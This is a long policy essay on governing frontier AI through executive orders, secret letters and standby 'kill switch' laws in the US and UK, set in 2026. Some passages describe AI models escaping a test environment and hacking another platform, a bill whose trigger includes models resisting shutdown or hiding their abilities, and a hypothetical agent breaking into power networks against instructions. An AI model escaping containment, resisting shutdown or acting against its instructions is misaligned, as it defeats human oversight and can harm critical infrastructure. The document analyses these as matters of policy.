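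Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). His criticism is fair about the 498-day gap, but the June order did not restore the compulsory reports that Biden had sought from developers and Trump had cancelled. It asked developers to volunteer instead.

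### Why a power to repeal has value

When officials know little about a technology, a rule they can easily repeal may be worth trying even if a permanent one is not. Suppose they think a new safeguard has a 40% chance of benefiting society by $10 million a year and a 60% chance of costing it $10 million a year. After one year they will know which is true.

If nobody can repeal the safeguard for ten years, its expected value is 10 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10) = −$20 million, so they should not adopt it. If they can repeal it after the first year, they expect to lose $2 million in that year. They then have a 40% chance of nine good years, worth 0.4 × 9 × 10 = $36 million, which raises the total expected value to $34 million.

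The American Enterprise Institute used the same logic to argue for waiting, but here it favours acting early and staying ready to stop. That approach works only if officials base their decisions on evidence, which the budget office came closer to doing than Trump did in January 2025. The office revised the AI guidance after a review and kept most of it, whereas Trump cancelled Biden's order first and asked for the review afterwards.

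The calculation also assumes that companies respond as fully to a temporary rule as to a permanent one, but they have good reason not to.

### A company that expects repeal

Suppose a four-year federal rule requires a company to test its models and report the results. The company can build its own secure testing laboratory now for $10 million or hire contractors for $4 million a year. An election falls at the end of the first year, and the company thinks a new president may then repeal the rule.

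If the chance of repeal is *p*, the contractors' expected cost, in millions of dollars, is 4 + 3 × 4 × (1 − *p*) = 16 − 12*p*. The laboratory is cheaper only if *p* is below 50%. The right-hand column shows what changes if a state law still requires half the contractors' work after a federal repeal.

| Chance of federal repeal | Contractors' expected cost: federal rule only | Contractors' expected cost: state law as well |
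|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16 million | $16 million |
| 25% | $13 million | $14.5 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $13 million |
| 75% | $7 million | $11.5 million |

With only the federal rule and a 75% chance of repeal, the company hires contractors, which satisfies the rule but builds nothing lasting. If the rule survives, the company pays $16 million for work it could have done for $10 million. With the state law in place, the laboratory is the better choice in every row. Overlapping rules, which Trump's order on state laws treats as a burden, can therefore make a company's investment safer.

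Agencies likewise have more reason to hire AI specialists and set up oversight if they expect the next president to keep using them. Brookings counts this as a benefit of the continuity in the budget office's guidance. Lost expertise also takes a long time to replace, as the US Tech Force's slow start showed.

Frazier and Rozenshtein add that businesses may hesitate to adopt new models if they cannot tell what risks they are taking on. They also published a warning, 17 days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, that a government without a settled process would overreach in a crisis. In their view, stability has to come from Congress.

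A statute is less likely to be repealed than an executive action, but legislators can still delay or replace it. European legislators postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. A company that prepared early for either law would have spent some money too soon or for nothing.

### How long executive orders last

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and they or their successors have formally revoked only about a quarter. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those closing offices for a holiday, about 11% were revoked during the next full presidential term. The chance of revocation in that term was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the successor came from the other party, after controlling for factors such as war and inflation.

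In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied revocations of executive orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating what affects how long something lasts. How long an order lasted depended partly on whether the current president was politically close to the one who signed it, and on how strong its basis in statute was. Orders also lasted longer if the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress when the order was signed. Thrower argues that presidents facing a hostile Congress write more moderate orders, which later presidents have less reason to revoke.

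An order's content also affects how likely it is to be revoked. Presidents have revoked 30% of ordinary orders, but only 21% of those that directly released, moved or set aside government property or staff. Revoking an order to sell land, for example, doesn't return land already sold. Orders that directly handled property or staff made up most of the total until the early 1950s, but only about a fifth since the 1980s. Biden's AI order mainly told agencies to start work, which is much easier to stop.

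These figures poorly predict what will happen to a prominent AI order, because most orders are routine and nobody bothers to revoke them. Formal revocation is also an imperfect measure of whether a policy is still in effect. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of which had already served their purpose, while much of Biden's AI guidance for agencies continued after his order was revoked.

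Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* offers a different reason why orders may seem fragile. In its mathematical model, interest groups press a president and Congress for a policy, and a hostile president and Congress later take over. Strong groups get statutes and can defend them afterwards, while weak groups have to settle for orders, which they then lose because they are still weak. Orders might therefore disappear more often than statutes even if both were equally easy to repeal.

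The exception is an order that strengthens its supporters. Foster's example is the Obama administration's decision not to enforce federal cannabis law against markets that states had legalised. The industry grew. Trump's first attorney general withdrew the policy in January 2018, but enforcement had not visibly resumed two years later. One case cannot prove the theory, but the theory fits the AI record reasonably well. Biden's reporting duty gave companies little reason to defend it, whereas looser chip controls gave Nvidia billions of dollars in possible sales to protect.

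### Permissions are harder to take back

Premise 5 is more accurate for restrictions than for permissions. When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, customers got the model back, although they and Anthropic could not recover the lost weeks. By contrast, BIS can cancel a chip export licence before the chips leave, but a new order will not bring back chips already running in a Chinese data centre or model weights already published.

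Restrictions can also have lasting effects, as Beijing showed when it discouraged purchases of the H200. But an official who is unsure whether a chip or a set of weights is dangerous can wait a month and still approve it, while an approval given today may be impossible to withdraw. That favours a short delay, provided officials use the time to assess the danger.

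## The democratic cost of governing AI by executive action

Premise 6, that the public keeps enough control over what the executive does, is easier to test in five parts:

1. **Authorisation:** elected lawmakers gave the government this power.
2. **Publicity:** people can read the measure and the reasons for it.
3. **Equal treatment:** the same rule applies to everyone who poses the same danger.
4. **A hearing:** those affected can object before officials decide.
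5. **Accountability:** courts, lawmakers or voters can later correct a misuse of the power.

### A rule, a letter and an accord

The table scores three acts on each part, from 0 (absent) to 3 (fully present). The rule is the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for regular reports from AI developers, scored as if it had become final. The letter took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and the accord is the White House Accord of September 2026.

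| Part | Published rule | Secret letter | Signed accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 2: the DPA probably covers reports, less clearly permanent ones | 1: Congress allowed controls on exports, but remote access may not be one | 0: lawmakers had no part in it |
| Publicity | 3: text, reasons and estimated burden all published | 0: the government published neither the letter nor technical findings | 2: text published, but audit results can stay private |
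| Equal treatment | 3: one threshold for every developer | 0: one company, though it says rival models could do the same | 1: same terms for six signatories, none for other companies |
| A hearing | 3: a month of public comments | 1: the two sides dispute what officials asked of Anthropic beforehand | 1: companies helped shape it, the public did not |
| Accountability | 3: ordinary court review, and Congress could cancel it | 1: questions in Congress, but little court review | 1: deadlines the public can check, but no stated penalty |

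The scores are rough judgements, but the rule ranks first however a reader weights the five parts, because it scores highest on each. The accord ranks above the letter unless authorisation is weighted much more heavily than publicity and equal treatment. Premise 6 is therefore fairly safe for the rule and very weak for the letter. But the rule never took effect, while the letter worked within hours, which is a problem for anyone who wants both speed and control.

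Publishing a rule does not guarantee a hearing or accountability. The chip rule of November 2026 was public, but it took effect within days, before officials had considered any comments, and companies have little chance of challenging it in court. It would score about 1 on each.

The letter's low scores match a complaint by Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Krikorian objects that the government published no threshold or technical finding and offered no independent review or way to contest the order. Meanwhile, Krikorian adds, officials told the government's AI testers not to publish. Mozilla had an interest in the outcome because it had used early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in one release of Firefox. But most of the complaint is about procedure, and it would be just as strong if the model were dangerous.

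The accord has a different weakness, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the promises that he and the other executives signed. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan argues that officials who merely ratify companies' proposals do not meet the spirit of a democratic process. Khan also warns that "adaptive" institutions are discretionary, and that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with.

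### Locke on acting without a law

The classic defence of executive discretion is in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke defines prerogative as a power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He gives three reasons for it: a legislature is not always in session, it has too many members to act quickly, and nobody can foresee every case. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from the house next door.

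A newly discovered way around a hacking model's safeguards fits that example fairly well. Officials might have needed Anthropic's model offline for a few days even if the company had done nothing wrong. But Locke justified this discretion only until the legislature could "conveniently be assembled". When Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent his letter, Congress was already considering a bill to grant the power over remote access that he claimed. Locke's argument would support a short order while Congress decided, but Lutnick's order had no end date.

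Locke expected the public to judge prerogative by its results. He wrote that people seldom question it while it serves them, and that when a dispute arises, its tendency to help or harm them "will easily decide that question". This test is hard to apply to the June letter because the government has not released the evidence that would show whether the letter helped.

President Trump made a much simpler case for discretion on 14 September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Locke would have accepted part of this, since he thought a good prince "cannot have too much prerogative". But he also repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat those princes' actions as precedent.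 Someone who trusts Trump to switch off a model by letter should ask whether they would trust a president from the other party to do the same.

### Does politics restrain the executive?

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Posner and Vermeule compared the American government's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crash of 2008. Drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, they argued that legislatures "come too late" to a crisis. Lawmakers lack the motive and the information to prepare for one, and once it starts they cannot manage it themselves, so they give the executive broad new powers. The executive then improvises measures for particular people and companies under vague statutes. Posner and Vermeule's account describes Lutnick's letter well.

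They do not conclude that the president is unrestrained. Vermeule (2011), in *The Constitution in 2020*, says that legal checks on a modern president are feeble, but that he is "enslaved to the opinion polls" and that a large educated class watches for abuses. He also cites research finding that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 a year, in 1995 dollars, had slid into authoritarianism. That is some reassurance that democracy will survive, but little evidence about whether a president in a rich democracy will misuse a power over a handful of companies.

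The AI record gives this theory mixed support. Within days, more than 80 security specialists called the June shutdown reckless, according to Krikorian, and the government ended it in under three weeks. Vermeule's educated class seems to have influenced that decision, although Anthropic had also added a filter and made promises by then.

The general public's views have had less visible effect. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump still kept to voluntary safeguards. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in November found that 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved (EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

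One explanation is that most voters care more about other things. In the same survey by Navigator Research, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, against 61% for inflation and the cost of living. The figure for AI had been 7% in December 2025, so political pressure may grow. But voters cannot punish a president for a letter they have never heard of, and Trump cannot run for a third term.

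Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, reviewed Posner and Vermeule's later book and objected that law and politics work together rather than replacing each other. Huq's best example against the idea that Congress hardly mattered is from the 2008 crash, when Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for legislation. Paulson had the expertise and the emergency on his side, but he still needed a statute to get the money.

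Huq's view fits the AI cases better. In both, political pressure depended on information or leverage that came from a legal power. The public learned how weak the Pentagon's case against Anthropic was because the company sued and a judge described the evidence. Members of Congress could press the Commerce Department about the June letter partly because they control its budget.

### Speed and permanent emergencies

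Posner and Vermeule think legislatures fall behind mainly in fast-moving conditions. In *Time and the Separation of Powers*, the political theorist Scheuerman (2024) examines the assumptions about time behind the division of government into branches. Elections, debate and court hearings take time, and a faster society leaves less time for them. IPS Journal's *Welcome to high speed democracy* quotes Scheuerman describing liberal democracy as "dependent on slow rather than fast passage of time", and warns that acceleration leads to government by fiat.

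The experience with AI supports only part of this. Presidents were no faster than California's legislature at imposing duties on every developer, but a single letter bound Anthropic the same evening. The speed therefore seems to come more from acting without general rules and public reasons than from acting through the executive.

Some scholars fear that emergency government will become normal. Huq cites Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin, who have called the American presidency a "constitutional dictatorship". Posner and Vermeule partly confirm the worry, because they say their account of a dominant executive is not limited to crises.

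AI policy offers some evidence of this. President Biden's 2023 order relied partly on an emergency declared eight years earlier. The Commerce Department used private letters to restrict chip exports for years before it sent one about AI models. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit a release instead of ordering it to. Outsiders cannot easily tell which practice is becoming normal, because the department does not have to disclose its letters.

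### The case for a president who acts

Defenders of executive action can reply that a president is elected too, and by the whole country. Congress can be deadlocked, or captured by the companies it is supposed to regulate. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress has still passed no law on frontier models. A president who imposed safeguards would arguably follow voters' wishes more closely than a Congress that did nothing.

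Voters did not choose inaction either, and it lets company executives make important decisions on which users have no vote. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos. When it released Fable 5, it also used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities, without telling the users. It apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

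This is a good argument for acting without waiting for Congress, but a poor one for acting secretly or against one company. Public comment and legislation take time, but Lutnick could have published a threshold and a summary of his reasons the same evening, leaving out the details of the jailbreak. An election gives a president the right to use the powers of the office, but it does not show that voters approve of each use, and they can judge what a president did only if they know about it.

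The argument from deadlock also fails for Trump's campaign against state AI laws, because he was trying to undo or weaken laws that elected legislatures had passed, in Minnesota's case almost unanimously.

### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

Favouritism is a particular danger in AI because only about five companies, by Khan's count, build the most capable models. Officials know each of these companies by name and may also be its customers. They can aim a rule at one critic more easily than if the rule covered thousands of banks. They can also hurt a company without winning in court, because a few weeks offline can send its customers to a competitor. The Stimson Center warns that officials can use export controls and reviews of new models to discipline companies they regard as disobedient, as well as for safety.

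The best evidence of punishment comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it is not conclusive. One court found retaliation for the company's public criticism, while the appeals court that ruled on the Pentagon's other exclusion order saw a different motive.

The case that the June letter was also a punishment is weaker. The government soon pressured OpenAI too, and the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no obvious reason to want the company's models offline.

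The evidence that companies were rewarded for loyalty mostly concerns access, and none of it proves that anyone traded loyalty for favours. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump shortly before he postponed his order on frontier models, while smaller developers could not read the framework that followed. The Justice Department also supported Musk's company xAI in lawsuits against two states. But Trump had already announced a policy of challenging state AI laws, so the department might have done the same for another company.

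Secrecy makes the suspicion hard to confirm or rule out. If Lutnick had published the level of hacking ability that triggered his letter, anyone could have checked whether OpenAI's models reached it too. Without a published standard, a developer may be unable to tell an honest safety order from a punishment. It then has good reason to keep its criticism to itself, even if officials never intended to punish anyone.

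### Who Americans want to set the rules

Pollsters have asked directly who should make or enforce AI rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) report two Fox News polls. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports Gallup's results.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
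|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should create the rules? (several answers possible) | government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? (asked about each) | tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
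| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom do you trust most to regulate AI? (pick three) | independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international body 21%, none of those listed 17% |

The December 2025 poll is the most relevant to premise 6 because it listed the president separately from Congress. 11% chose the president, less than half the share that chose Congress. But Congress was not popular either, and the tech industry came first. The poll also predates the hacking results and the shutdown of 2026, so opinions may have changed.

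The answers depend heavily on the choices offered. Vigers and Lall reported that 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. The advocacy group Public Citizen says in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an April digest of polls, that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. The group campaigns for regulation and chose which polls to include.

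Trust in the federal government also seems to depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Support for executive discretion could therefore move from one party to the other at the next election, as Locke's warning about successors suggests.

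One of the most popular options is a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, which 74% of voters wanted in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). A president cannot create an agency with new powers over private companies by executive order, so Congress would have to set one up. But in October 2026, 54% of registered voters said Congress was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 57% said the same of the Trump administration, according to a Taiwanese report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

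## Emergency laws written in advance

A standby emergency power is a power that a legislature enacts before an emergency and that the executive may use only after a stated trigger. Legislators set its limits before they know which company it will affect, and officials can still act within hours. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, he acted quickly but without such limits, because he relied on an export statute that has no procedure for shutting down a model.

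As Mason explains in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, Britain entered the Second World War with emergency laws that officials had designed to be reversible and to stay under Parliament's control. A "War Book" gave departments step-by-step instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing.

Anyone drafting a standby law has to make six main choices:

1. the trigger: what must happen, or what officials must believe, before they can act
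2. the decision-maker
3. the measures that person can order
4. the time limit on an order
5. review: who can question an order or overturn it
6. the penalties for disobeying.

### An American bill and a British amendment

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu cited the incident and the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The draft text is dated 13 July, so Lieu had written most of the bill before OpenAI's disclosure.

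The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend risky accounts, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their systems, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*.

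In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on the amendment, and 11 other MPs supported it. The amendment, published in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow ministers to create the power through regulations.

| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
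|---|---|---|
| Trigger | an incident "has occurred": a model resists shutdown, hides its abilities, pursues an unintended goal, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage | reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise an important network, with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale harm |
| Decision-maker | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State |
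| Measures | anything proportionate, from suspending accounts to a full shutdown | shutting down a data centre or an AI system running in one |
| Time limit | none | none |
| Review | company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, and can go to the D.C. Circuit; report to Congress, with no deadline | report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate; High Court can overturn enforcement action and award compensation |
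| Penalties | up to $20 million a day for defying an order | a criminal offence for data centres that break the rules on being ready for a shutdown |

Neither proposal limits how long an order can last, so a minister could keep a model offline indefinitely without having to justify the order again.

Another problem with the American trigger is that it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models escaped during a test, so the company could argue that the exclusion covers the incident that made the bill urgent. The government could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the models broke into another company's systems. The government's reading seems better, but clearer wording would prevent the dispute.

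Lutnick's order would match the bill's terms even less closely, because a gap in Fable 5's safeguards creates a risk of human misuse, not of a model pursuing its own goal. The bill therefore probably would not have authorised the shutdown that Lieu cited to support it. It also would not repeal the export powers that Lutnick used, so officials could keep sending letters whenever they found the new procedure inconvenient.

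Sobel's amendment is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. But it covers only AI available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK, and a model still in development usually isn't available to either. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the text could be the first to define superintelligence in law. The definition appears only in a list of topics for six-monthly reports to Parliament and does not affect when a minister could act.

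The penalties in the American bill would hit smaller companies much harder than larger ones. The smallest company it covers earns about $1.4 million a day from AI, so a $20 million daily fine would be nearly 15 times its daily AI revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and the same fine would take about 15% of that. The Secretary must hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so in an emergency the government would depend more on the Attorney General asking a court to enforce the order.

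### What happened to the British amendment

The Commons debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June 2026, four days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The Labour MP Melanie Ward cited that letter as evidence that even an administration averse to regulation saw the danger. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament's debates, she also said that any operator ordered to shut down would have an immediate right to High Court review. The amendment mentions the High Court only in connection with follow-up enforcement, such as closing premises, though an operator could still challenge a minister's decision through the ordinary procedure.

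The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill already let the government give directions to the organisations it regulates when a threat to their networks endangers national security. Such a direction could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". MPs did not vote on Sobel's amendment. They voted on three others, listed in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the Bill passed the Commons that day.

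Narayan's answer deals with only part of the problem, because ministers could tell a power company to stop using a model but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

In the Lords, the government then proposed a broader power, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Ministers could forbid specified kinds of organisation to use a supplier's goods or services if a national security risk "arises or could arise" from them. Unlike Sobel's amendment, this power would not require a network to have been compromised first. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and ministers would normally have to consult the supplier first and give reasons. But they could skip both steps on national security grounds, and they could forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists, which would make the power's use much harder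 for the public to see than under Sobel's amendment.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed giving the AI Security Institute power to set safety standards for certain frontier systems and suspend any that did not meet them. The institute could act when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to networks that essential services rely on, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he also called for a "democratically accountable means" of halting a runaway system as a last resort.

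### Britain's general emergency law

In autumn 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reported that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI, as quoted by Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. According to TIME, the centre wanted officials to be able to restrict public access to AI models and make technology companies share information in an emergency.

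That conclusion needs some qualification, because Britain already has a very broad standby power in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 updated emergency legislation from 1920, according to the UK Government's *The Amber Book*. The government can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must also be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations can then do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then.

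If an AI agent were disabling the electricity grid, ministers could probably use the Act to switch off a British data centre. The centre's argument is stronger on preparation. Ministers cannot use the Act until an emergency is under way or imminent, so it would not help them learn beforehand which models are dangerous. A data centre also cannot install a secure line to the government, or practise an orderly shutdown, in the middle of an attack. Sobel's amendment would require both in advance.

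Ministers may also hesitate to use such a broad power. They did not use it during the Covid pandemic, and Mason says officials still dispute why. Parliament instead passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of its introduction. A frightened legislature can act fast, but it then has little time to debate limits. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* asks for views ahead of a review in 2027, which gives ministers a chance to consider AI before they need the Act.

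### Requiring a court's approval first

Anthropic drafted a bill that would involve a judge earlier in the process. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

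Anthropic had an interest in such a limit, having lost two models to an unexplained letter four months earlier. The limit still has merit, because officials would have to state their evidence before a shutdown instead of weeks afterwards. It could also work quickly, since American federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side.

The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. A government might have good evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon but no evidence that anyone plans to use it that way. The danger would be serious but not imminent, and the developer could publish the weights before a court could act.

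### China adds AI to an existing system

Chinese authorities have added AI to their general emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

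1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI. Its guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Many AI services must also pass a security assessment before public release, so Chinese officials have less need for a separate emergency power to block a new model.

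Zhang and colleagues consider the system underdeveloped for catastrophes, because most current rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They recommend making developers commit in advance to specific safeguards for each dangerous capability that tests might find. Unlike the American bill and Sobel's amendment, this approach would require the developer to respond to a test result, before anyone was hurt.

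### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose both proposals are law and British ministers have written the regulations they need. An American company sells an AI agent to power companies in both countries and runs it in data centres in Virginia and near London.

| Hour | Event | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's tests show that the agent can break into the software that controls substations | no order possible, because the Act excludes tests | no order possible, because no network is compromised |
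| 6 | Against instructions, the agent breaks into a power company's network in each country | an order is now possible, but the developer has 15 days to report the incident | an order is now possible if the minister has reasonable grounds to think large-scale disruption likely |
| 8 | The power companies alert their governments | Homeland Security consults Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | the minister need not consult anyone |
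| 10 | Both governments act | the developer must stop the agent on all its servers | British data centres must stop running the agent |
| 11 | The servers stop | the developer saves the weights and activity records and notifies users | the developer may serve British customers from Ireland |
| 58 | – | deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider | – |
| 178 | – | latest time for the Secretary's answer; silence means no | deadline for the report to Parliament |

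The order stays in force throughout. In the United States, the developer has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

The first six hours are the most worrying, because a shutdown would do the most good then, but neither government could order one and the developer would not have to tell either of them about the test. The British government's own proposal would work better then, because as soon as ministers learned that a risk could arise, they could tell power companies to stop using the agent. Clement-Jones's proposal might allow a full suspension if the agent failed one of the institute's standards.

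The two proposals also differ in reach. The American order goes to the developer, which controls the model wherever it runs. The British order goes to data centres in Britain, so the work could continue abroad if the developer moved it or its software redirected traffic automatically. Kill switches in Britain would not control a model running in Virginia, although Ward told MPs they would give the country "sovereign control" over the worst risks of AI. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem* reports that Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposals but warned that several factors could hinder them.

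Stopping the agent would not undo the break-in either. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, told Computer Weekly that an agent may already have built attack tools and established itself on its target's network. Engineers at the power companies would still have to find and remove whatever it left behind.

### How emergencies become permanent

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly because presidents had left old emergencies in force for decades. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice. President Carter's emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, was still in force more than 45 years later.

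Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not override the executive this way without presenting the measure to the president. Since 1985 Congress has therefore needed a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice ending an emergency that the president wants to keep takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

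The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a different rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president could act alone only briefly. The legislature would then have to approve the emergency every two months, by a larger majority each time. The table applies this rule to Congress, assuming every member votes.

| Period | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes |
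|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | more than half | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Each later two months | 80% | 348 | 80 |

South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension of an emergency and 60% for later ones.

Ackerman's rule would be a good safeguard against using a shutdown to punish a critic, since the government would soon need votes from the opposition. But it suits a temporary crisis better than a permanently dangerous technology. A model that can help design a biological weapon is just as dangerous after six months, when 21 senators could bring it back online by refusing to renew the order. Congress would need to pass an ordinary law to deal with such a danger. Congress could also repeal Ackerman's rule by an ordinary majority, because one Congress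 cannot bind the next.

Even a simple expiry date would improve both AI proposals. An order might lapse after 14 days unless a court or the legislature extended it. The DPA's lapse in 2025 shows the risk of relying on the legislature alone. Letting a court grant a short extension would reduce that risk.

### Vague triggers and false alarms

Critics of standby powers worry that officials can stretch a vague trigger to cover almost anything. The American bill is open to this objection because its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case, outside testing, in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that could cover a customer service agent that gives unauthorised refunds. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a court should reject a full shutdown over refunds, but the company might spend weeks offline before the court ruled.

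A precise trigger can be worse than a vaguer one if it comes too late. A threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage is easy to verify, but emergency powers are meant to prevent such losses. Suppose a model left online has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that would cost *H*, and a shutdown costing *C* would prevent it. The shutdown is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the disaster would cost $10 billion and the shutdown $100 million, the shutdown is worthwhile at any probability above 1%.

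At that level, about 99 shutdowns in 100 would turn out to have been unnecessary. Companies and the public would soon stop trusting the officials who ordered them, even if every decision was sound. It makes sense to start with mild measures, such as slowing a model down or suspending a few accounts, and to require more evidence for a longer or wider restriction. The American bill asks the Secretary to consider such a graduated system when writing the rules, which could include switching to backup systems or an earlier version of the model. But officials could order these steps only after an incident.

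### Attacks on the switch, and abuse of it

A shutdown mechanism could become a target. Marlin warns that criminals might steal access to it, fake a government order or hold the mechanism for ransom. A false shutdown could also do harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model.

This is a good reason not to give officials the power to shut down models remotely. Developers can already switch off models on their own servers, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so a law only needs to create a reliable way to deliver an order to people who can check that it is genuine. Sobel's amendment would require secure communication channels and regular exercises. The American bill mentions neither, though the Homeland Security Department could require both in its rules.

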